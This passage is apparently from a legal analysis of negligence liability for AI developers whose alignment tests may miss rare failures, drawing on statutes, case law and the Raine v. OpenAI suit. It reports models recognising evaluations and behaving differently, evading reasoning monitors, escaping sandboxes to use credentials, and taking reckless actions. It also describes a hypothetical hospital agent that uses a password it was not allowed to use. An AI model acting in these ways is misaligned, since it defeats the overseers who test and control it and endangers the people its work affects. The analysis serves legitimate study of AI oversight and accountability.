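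California considered stronger provisions than those it enacted in SB 53. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted text does not require these audits.

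The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50, a service that summarises bills. Amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced that text. The ban would have given plaintiffs only limited help, because it restated the negligence standard and a jury would still have had to decide what was reasonable. An enforceable duty to undergo audits would have helped them more, because a court can establish whether an audit took place without a jury having to judge what was reasonable.

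New York's law could become more specific, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, which California's emergency services office lacks. If the department required a particular propensity evaluation, a developer's failure to run it would be good evidence of breach, though under New York's general approach to agency rules it would not establish breach automatically.

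### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state statutes altogether, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national policy on AI and directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect on these laws depends on the courts.

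Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes it as the latest attempt to replace state rules with federal ones. Its provisions on frontier models closely follow SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that section 121 would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argues that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption is so broad.

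Negligence law would probably survive that wording, because it applies to barges, eye doctors and software alike and so does not "specifically" regulate the development of AI. Developers would no doubt argue that a verdict finding their pre-release tests inadequate does, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating plainly whether ordinary tort claims remain. If the draft displaced SB 53 but not negligence law, plaintiffs would lose the presumption that comes from a violation of SB 53 but keep everything else, including the frameworks that developers have already published.

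### The European code and the voluntary standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a written standard for alignment testing. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The AI Act presumes these to be models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that sign must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

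Signatories must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The listed tendencies include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. Evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour, and guard against a model that deceives its testers. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

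OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaching that duty since August 2026. A signatory can use the code to show regulators that it complies, but Hurwitz and Lu point out that this presumption of compliance does not settle a negligence claim in any member state. In Germany, for instance, a victim can base a claim on the breach of a statute only if the statute was meant to protect individuals like her, which is much the same test as negligence per se.

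An American plaintiff can use a European code as evidence that a precaution is practical, though not as a statute. A developer that has promised the EU it will search for unexpected behaviour before release will have trouble persuading an American jury that such a search is impossible. On the other side, Hurwitz and Lu fairly point out that a developer that ignored the European standard but followed an equally good one from elsewhere might resemble the unlicensed practitioner in *Brown v. Shyne*, who had broken a rule without necessarily doing the work badly.

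The American and international standards are much less specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, organises its AI Risk Management Framework around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Companies that follow it regularly evaluate their systems for safety, document their methods, and decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework doesn't specify how many times to run an agent against a locked server, or what rate of break-ins is too high.

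ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI as a whole. An outside auditor can certify that the company has procedures for assessing risk and checking its systems. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on risk management. The hospital agent's developer might hold such a certificate and still have left the login alarm off. The certificate would show that the company had a process, but the patient's lawyer would ask how the company had used it to respond to the one break-in in four hundred runs.

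### What courts have done with standards

Hurwitz and Lu's survey is the best available evidence of how judges treat documents like these. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" near "liability", and for design cases that mentioned the main engineering standards bodies. They read the results by hand and found 107 cases that discussed industry standards in a relevant way. Most of their examples involve physical things such as ladders, forklifts and cars.

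The courts usually admitted a standard as one piece of evidence among several. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors hear about ISO standards but would not tell them that a violation was automatically a breach. A standard can also give a defendant little protection. In a recent trial over Tesla's Autopilot, the judge allowed Tesla to rely on an engineering standard that classifies levels of automation, which supported its argument that the driver had to supervise the car. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

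Courts have treated standards published after the fact differently depending on what a party wanted to prove with them. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. This distinction will come up often in alignment testing because the field changes so fast. A plaintiff injured in 2025 could use a test standard from 2027 to argue that a test had been feasible, but she would need other evidence that a careful developer would have known to run it.

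Courts also asked whether the standard applied to the defendant. Several excluded workplace safety rules from cases against manufacturers because those rules bind employers. The patient would face the same problem if they tried to use the hospital's own computer security obligations against the developer. Compliance helped defendants most on punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. In 2015, a federal court in Georgia threw out a claim for punitive damages because the forklift met the relevant standards.

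The survey's central finding, that compliance is almost never conclusive, agrees with long-established doctrine, but it should not be treated as a success rate. The sample is, by the survey's own account, incomplete and too small for statistical analysis. It contains only reported decisions, and most cases settle or end without one. The search terms also favoured cases in which somebody argued about a standard, so they would miss a defendant whose compliance persuaded the plaintiff not to sue.

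The article also calls for some caution because ChatGPT drafted the survey's main chapters. The authors gave it their case summaries and outlines, it looked for further patterns and wrote the draft, and Hurwitz then revised it. At least one footnote is garbled, listing a Pennsylvania case called *Estate of Hicks* a second time as a Michigan case with the database number of a New York decision. A lawyer should therefore check any case before citing it, but an error like that does not undermine a conclusion that the Restatements and standard textbooks also support.

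### When a developer breaks its own promise

A written standard can also come from the defendant. A plaintiff who discovers that a developer skipped a test promised in its safety framework will want the jury to treat the promise as the standard of care.

American courts generally let the jury consider a defendant's violation of its own policy, but don't treat it as decisive. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck without a working reversing alarm backed over a police officer and killed him. The company's safety policy required the alarm. The case was a criminal prosecution that used the ordinary negligence standard, and Massachusetts' highest court allowed the violation as evidence of negligence. The policy showed that the company knew of the danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

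A promise can sometimes create a duty of its own, but usually only if somebody relied on it or breaking it increased the danger. In litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court in Kansas declined in 2017 to find that the company's alleged promise to follow an industry policy created a duty, where the plaintiffs had lost only money. The hospital patient never read the developer's framework. But if the hospital bought the agent because the developer had promised to monitor it for unauthorised logins, and therefore didn't install its own alarm, the patient could base a claim on the hospital's reliance. A false claim about testing puts the developer at even greater legal risk. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a company advertised that its equipment met a standard without having tested it, and the court let experts testify about that as part of negligence and warranty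 claims.

A serious argument against treating a broken promise as breach is that it would discourage developers from making specific promises. Suppose one developer promises 500 runs of a test, completes 400 and releases its agent, while a competitor promises nothing and completes 50. If the promise sets the standard, the first developer is liable and its competitor may not be, even though the competitor tested less. Lawyers would then advise companies to promise less, or to write "we may consider" in place of "we will", and the public would learn less about what developers do. The low scores that SaferAI researchers gave existing frameworks suggest that many are already vague.

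SB 53 weakens this argument for catastrophic risks, because a large developer must now publish a framework and can already be fined for departing from it. But the developer can still write a modest framework, or weaken an ambitious one as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore still have an incentive to promise little, and that incentive would be stronger if every broken promise led automatically to damages.

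The usual rule handles the problem reasonably well. A jury that hears about the 500 promised runs can also hear why the developer stopped at 400. If the developer replaced the last 100 with a better test, it has a good explanation. If a manager cut them to meet a launch date, the promise shows that the company thought those runs were worth doing. The competitor that ran 50 should not escape scrutiny either, because a plaintiff suing it can use the first developer's promise to show what was feasible.

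### Making compliance a defence

Some proposals would give developers protection that ordinary negligence law does not. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let a developer opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Several such bodies would compete under government oversight.

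Ball, a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough to frontier AI. He wants the private bodies to examine whole companies, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Companies could also share safety research through such a body when sharing it directly might break competition law. Victims could benefit because a good certifier could prevent injuries, whereas a jury only hears about them years later.

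The protection Ball describes does not cover misalignment, so even with a certificate, the hospital agent's developer would have to defend its testing in court. Developers would therefore have a reason to blame harm on misuse, arguing that a customer caused it by writing careless instructions or giving the agent too much access. Many real incidents will involve both misuse and misalignment.

Legislators have proposed broader versions. An early draft of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that Fathom supported, would have made private certification a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, whether or not the harm came from misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain information about their models and are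 not reckless.

The case against these defences is strongest where the science of testing is weakest, because a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. No certifier can yet reliably predict that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. Certifiers that compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would prevent harm only if government noticed the leniency first. A protected developer also has less reason to look for dangers that its certifier doesn't check for, and if one of them causes harm, the victim bears the loss.

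A rebuttable presumption suits alignment testing better than immunity, because it would reward a developer for passing a demanding outside review and still let a plaintiff show that the reviewers had missed something obvious. Texas presumes that a product is not defective if it meets the federal safety standards for the risk in question, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan went further and made approval by the federal drug regulator an almost complete defence for drug companies, but its legislature repealed that protection in 2023.

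### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make careful testing less of a defence for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person need only prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. The patient could therefore claim under it, but the hospital could not, because the directive excludes claims by businesses.

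A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, regardless of what a reasonable company would have spent, so a developer cannot argue that the test that would have found the defect was too expensive. The relevant period also lasts as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers may be liable for defects that only a later method could reveal. The hospital agent's developer could not use the defence, because its own testers had seen the agent take the password.

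## When passing the tests is not enough

Now suppose the hospital agent's testers had seen nothing wrong. They ran it against a locked server 1,000 times with a password within reach, and every time it reported that it had been denied access and stopped. Months after release, it used a password in a real hospital, the monitors went dark, and the nurses missed the patient's cardiac arrest. The developer will tell the jury that its agent passed. How much that helps depends on what 1,000 passed tests can show, and on whether a careful developer would have known their limits.

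### What a thousand clean runs can show

If the agent breaks in on a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a break-in is (1 − p)^n. The developer wants to know how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians often use a 5% chance as the cutoff, so the limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

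The table applies this rule to the invented figure used earlier of 10,000 locked servers a year and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of $1.84 a run.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Break-ins a year at that rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 300 | $184 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 30 | $1,840 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 | $55,200 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 0.01 | $5.5 million |

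So 1,000 clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate just under 0.3%. Even the original agent's rate of one in 400 is below that.

Some misbehaviour is much rarer than that. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one kind that occurred when the model was trying to complete a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If the rate were one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain no examples about 90% of the time, but a model that gives ten million responses a day would produce about a thousand examples daily.

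The rule also assumes independent runs, which testers rarely have. A tester who writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times has 1,000 runs, but if the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, she has effectively sampled only 20 situations. Her clean record would then be unsurprising even if break-ins occurred in up to about 14% of similar scenarios. An expert witness for the patient would want to know how many different situations the developer had tried before giving much weight to the total number of runs.

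### Situations the tests left out

A larger sample doesn't show how an agent will behave in situations that the sample doesn't contain. The 3/n limit applies to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, and nobody can draw a fair sample of everything a hospital might ask an agent to do next year.

Suppose none of the 1,000 runs mentioned a deadline, and the agent breaks in only when it is given one, which it then does one time in ten. If 2% of real requests come with a deadline, it will break in about 20 times a year, and a million more runs without deadlines would never reveal the problem.

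Developers can reduce the gap by building tests from records of actual work, as OpenAI did when it simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Such tests are considerably better than invented scenarios. But the records show what people asked of earlier models, and customers give a more capable model harder work and wider access. Some behaviour also appears only when many agents share a system, so a test of one agent at a time could not have produced the message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a software store.

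### Models that recognise the test

Even a test that copies the hospital perfectly can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness, and they look for it in the model's written reasoning and internal calculations.

Signs of it have become common. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy, which are among the ones a safety tester cares about most. By the autumn, when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the institute's findings,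 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. (The 29% and 96% come from different tests, so the difference between them is not a measure of how fast awareness is growing.)

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card describes a similar problem. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, and it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But it also showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A jury therefore could not safely treat the similar scores as proof that its behaviour had not changed.

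In the worst case, the model would break rules only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected one in 96% of runs, only 40 of the developer's 1,000 runs would show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. The highest plausible failure rate would then rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

Real models are probably not that bad. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects what a model does. Its investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal calculations during an automated audit and judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much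 the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

The complaint is fair. Suspicion of a test can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. During UK AISI's test in July, for example, Mythos 5 attacked people it took to be simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether it would have behaved as well if it had thought the people were real.

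Mythos 5's history shows the risk of relying on overall ratings. In June 2026, a month before that test, Anthropic judged the model roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than most earlier Claude models. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, apparently aware that it was crossing a line, and that it had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. A customer who read only the comparison with other models would have missed these findings, which were the most useful information in the document.

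A developer that has published such doubts about its own tests also cannot easily claim in court that it thought a pass was conclusive.

### Tempting a model out of its sandbox

One of Anthropic's newer tests, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), is close to the hospital case. Claude gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help the model finish the task. Anthropic now runs the test, called Siren, on new Claude models before deployment.

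Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to another Chinese report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait may be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. Task descriptions can add urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each flawed one to protect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

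Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Those figures appear to count any use. 杨 reports lower rates of use without a reasonable justification, at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they usually did not use what they found.

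If each percentage comes from about 1,700 scenarios, the margin of error around 3% is nearly one percentage point. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could therefore be noise, but the fall from 39% is too large to be explained by chance. Anthropic thinks that training on respecting boundaries may have contributed to the fall, but has not fully established why its newer models do better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in replays of the July incident because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test.

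Anthropic warns that Siren's percentages are not real-world rates. They are probably too high for ordinary work, since the scenarios are designed to tempt the model, but they might be about right or even too low for a hospital that leaves passwords in old files and sets tight deadlines. A court could reasonably use them to compare two models, or one model with and without a safeguard, but not to calculate how many hospitals an agent would harm.

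### The state-of-the-art defence

A developer whose model passed its tests will argue that nobody had a better test. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. "State of the art" sometimes means what the industry customarily did, but more often it means the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. In that sense, the argument is that even a perfectly informed company could not have found the fault. In a negligence case this is not a separate defence, because the jury already has to consider what a reasonable developer could have known and done.

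The argument succeeded in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English case about two men paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of the anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant that seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew in 1947 that this could happen. The Court of Appeal ruled against the men, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". An AI developer deserves the same protection if the expert for the patient suing it relies on a testing method invented a year after the model's release.

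But the hospital in *Roe* didn't know about the danger, whereas a frontier developer does. It knows that models sometimes get round restrictions, that its tests miss rare failures, and that models often recognise when they are being tested. It lacks a reliable way to tell whether this particular model has the fault. The developer can use the defence against the accusation that it should have used a better test, but not against the accusation that it relied on a test it knew to be weak.

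The decision in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) depended on that distinction. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no screening test could identify which bags. The English High Court held the blood authority liable under strict product liability rules. It rejected the authority's development risks defence, the European version of the state-of-the-art argument, because the risk itself was known. If courts read the EU's revised directive in the same way, the defence will do little to protect developers from liability for misbehaviour that their own system cards already describe.

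The analogy is imperfect because every copy of a model is the same, while only some of the bags carried the virus. In negligence, knowing about a risk does not by itself make a defendant liable for it. The court must still ask what a careful company would have done with that knowledge.

### What care requires when the tests are weak

American courts faced almost the same question about blood and HIV. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), a woman caught the virus from a transfusion in 1983, about two years before a blood test for it became available. Her experts said that the blood bank should have questioned donors more directly and used a hepatitis test as a rough substitute, since people with AIDS often tested positive on it. The blood bank had followed its profession's usual practice, but Colorado's highest court ruled that she could try to prove that the practice itself was unreasonably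 lax, and ordered a new trial.

Neither precaution would have caught every infected donor. The case is useful for alignment testing because it shows that when there is no good test, we still have to ask what else reasonable care requires. A developer without a good alignment test has several partial substitutes, and reasonable care will often require more than one of them.

A developer can start by using **varied methods**, because similar tests tend to miss the same faults. Examining the model's internal calculations might reveal that it recognised a test, and outside testers may think of attacks that the developer's own staff did not. For example, an outside partner caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to see, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. OpenAI, which says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, also monitors training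 and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Some precautions reduce risk even if testing does not improve. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic added instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Combining these instructions with a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check on each action cut misaligned use to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Zero cases in about 1,700 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of almost 0.2%, and Anthropic says these measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox. But adding a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort, so after November 2026 the hospital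 agent's developer would need a very good reason for leaving it out.

**Disclosure** lets customers protect themselves. If the developer tells the hospital that its agent passed 1,000 runs but may act differently under deadlines, or when it detects no signs of a test, the hospital can keep the agent away from the monitor server or install its own alarm. A general warning such as "Our model may make mistakes" doesn't help the hospital choose precautions. Disclosure does less for the patient, who never saw the warning and couldn't have refused the agent. A developer therefore cannot satisfy its duty to her just by disclosing the risk in a system card.

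Developers have been reluctant to say how much risk remains after testing. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks that companies published between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or adequately allowed for false negatives, meaning dangerous models that pass. Companies have since changed their frameworks. The three wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their point about false negatives doesn't depend on that belief.

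The more recent practice of rating a risk as "low" is still hard to use in court, because a jury cannot compare "low" with the cost of a precaution. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 that rating for high-stakes unsafe behaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he calls the company's assessments of this kind "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without saying what result would have changed it. A range with reasons would be more useful to a jury, though demanding an exact probability would only produce false precision.

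**Limited release** reduces the number of people at risk while the developer learns more. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. This shows that a developer can offer one model on different terms to different customers. But the arrangement is meant to stop misuse, and vetting customers does little about an agent that breaks rules while working for an honest customer. For the hospital agent, the useful limits would be on what it can access, such as keeping it to office computers until it had gone several months without trouble.

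**Monitoring** matters most when a model behaves well only in tests, because it can catch the first failure in real use and prevent a second. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of one oversight system. A developer with weak audits therefore needs stronger monitoring. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps. A developer that relies on monitoring to excuse a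 weak test should therefore expect to be asked how often the monitor works.

### Whether the release itself can be careless

Sometimes all of this will leave a substantial risk. The developer has varied its tests, warned its customers and switched on the alarm, and it still doesn't know whether the model will do something terrible. Weil, who favours strict liability, thinks negligence law fails at this point. Step by step, and simplified, his argument runs:

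1. A developer is negligent only if it left out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken.
2. For some misaligned behaviour, nobody knows of a precaution that works, short of not building or releasing the model.
3. Courts examine how carefully a company carried on its activity. They rarely ask whether it should have carried on the activity at all.
4. The victim therefore has no negligence claim, and the developer has no financial reason to hold the model back.

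Weil would add punitive damages to strict liability, which would give developers a reason to avoid disasters too large for any company to pay for.

Ramakrishnan can accept the first two steps. He disputes the third, arguing that a jury can judge the release itself. He relies on an American case about a diet drug and an English case about cricket.

*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) concerned a woman who took the drug Redux for a few months in 1997 and died of a lung disease in 2004. Her mother claimed that the drug was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it. Wyeth argued that Pennsylvania law allowed claims about manufacturing faults and missing warnings, but not this one. The state's highest court disagreed. It held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it puts a drug on the market, or keeps it there, when it knows or should know that the drug is too harmful for anyone to take.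 The court did not decide whether Redux was such a drug.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground in Manchester and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in roughly thirty years, and the House of Lords ruled for the club because the risk was so small. Lord Reid added that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He would not have accepted the difficulty of precautions as a defence.

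Ramakrishnan seems right that these cases answer Weil on doctrine. Nothing in the definition of negligence exempts the decision to go ahead. *Lance* is particularly helpful because Pennsylvania doesn't apply strict liability to the design of prescription drugs, so without a negligence claim the victims would have had no remedy for a drug that nobody should take. A court that refuses to treat AI models as products would face a similar gap. The ruling also covers companies that keep selling such a drug, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours of learning that it is dangerous.

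They are weaker as precedents. *Lance* binds only Pennsylvania's courts, and "too harmful for anyone" would be very hard to prove of a model that helps millions of people. The cricket club won its case, so Lord Reid's remark was not necessary to the decision. His refusal to consider the difficulty of precautions also conflicts with the Hand formula. Two years later, in *Latimer v AEC* (1953), the House of Lords considered the case of a worker who slipped on a factory floor after a flood, although the owners had spread all the sawdust they had. The judges did ask whether a careful employer would have shut the factory, and decided the danger was not serious enough to require it.

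American judges have hesitated even more over useful products. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man hurt himself diving into a shallow pool with a slippery vinyl bottom. New Jersey's highest court said a jury could find the pool's risks greater than its usefulness even if nobody could make a safer one. In 1987 the state legislature largely took that power away from juries. It kept an exception for extremely unsafe products, but only if they have little or no usefulness, which nobody could say of a frontier model. *O'Brien* was about strict products liability, so it does not prevent a negligence claim. But the legislature's response suggests how legislators might react to a verdict that a popular model should not exist.

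So Weil is probably right about what most courts would do if a plaintiff's only argument was that nobody should have released the model. He is less convincing about how often a plaintiff would have to rely on that argument, because the Siren results suggest that cheap precautions prevent much of the rule-breaking researchers have seen so far. Weil's case is strongest for a model that hides its tendencies from every test and monitor. Researchers have no proven way to find such a model, and a court would have little evidence that the developer should have suspected those tendencies.

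Uncertainty about the tests can also decide whether a release was reasonable. Suppose again that 1% of break-ins cause a death or serious injury and that each counts as a $10 million loss. If all 1,000 of the developer's clean runs count, the limit of 0.3% means at most about $3 million of expected harm a year. If only 40 count, because the model identified the others as likely tests, the limit on expected harm rises to about $70 million a year. An agent that prevents $20 million of harm a year by installing updates promptly is clearly worth releasing in the first case but may not be in the second. The patient could not win by pointing to the $70 million, because it is an upper limit and she has to prove what was probable. But she could fairly ask why the developer chose the interpretation of its results that allowed it to release.

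Her lawyers would be wise to argue only that the developer should have kept its agent away from servers that run medical equipment until it had better evidence, rather than attack the whole release. Judges are used to deciding whether a company should have offered a product more narrowly. The jury could also find for the patient without deciding that hospitals should do without the agent. The developer would need to explain what the hospital gained by giving the agent access to the heart monitors on the first day.

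## What the first lawsuits say about safety testing

Families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing the chatbot too little before release. Iowa and California have sued over the way it tests agents. OpenAI has responded with denials and defences, and no court has yet weighed the accusations. The rulings so far have mostly settled preliminary questions, such as whether a case can go ahead and where.

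### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He came to confide in it about suicide, and he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They blame GPT-4o, the model he used, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch a day before Google presented its rival model, Gemini. They say Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

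They also criticise the tests themselves. Adam had talked to GPT-4o for months, but by their account OpenAI tested it on one dangerous request at a time. The model scored 100% in these tests on requests for instructions about self-harm. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. The rest of its defence mainly concerns causation and Adam's conduct. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke the terms of use by getting round the safeguards.

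The Raines measure OpenAI's care against the company's own plan, as a plaintiff can with any policy a company has broken. OpenAI relies on the result, and would say that a week of testing was good enough because the model passed.

The shortened schedule is probably the weaker part of the Raines' case. The Washington Post's July 2024 report on the rushed week described tests for catastrophic harms. Another two months of checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon would not have revealed how it responds to a suicidal teenager, so the Raines need to show what the missing weeks would have covered.

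Their complaint about single prompts is stronger because it names a specific precaution. Testing a chatbot in conversation requires no new science and costs little more than testing it on single questions. OpenAI's claim that the model passed also carries less weight if the test left out the kind of conversation at issue in the case. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. That supports the Raines' account of how the model behaved, but they still have to prove that OpenAI should have known about the problem in May 2024.

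The Raines may also have trouble getting the 73.5% figure before the jury. OpenAI published the newer test with GPT-5, after Adam's death, so the bar on evidence of later improvements may apply. They could reply that the score is a finding about the old model, not an improvement to it. They also have a strict products liability claim, and the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to such claims.

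Eleven months passed between the release of GPT-4o and Adam's death, so what OpenAI did during that time may matter more than the rushed week of testing. The Raines allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. If that is right, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no adequate plan for responding to it. A jury could find that careless without deciding how long the tests in May 2024 should have lasted.

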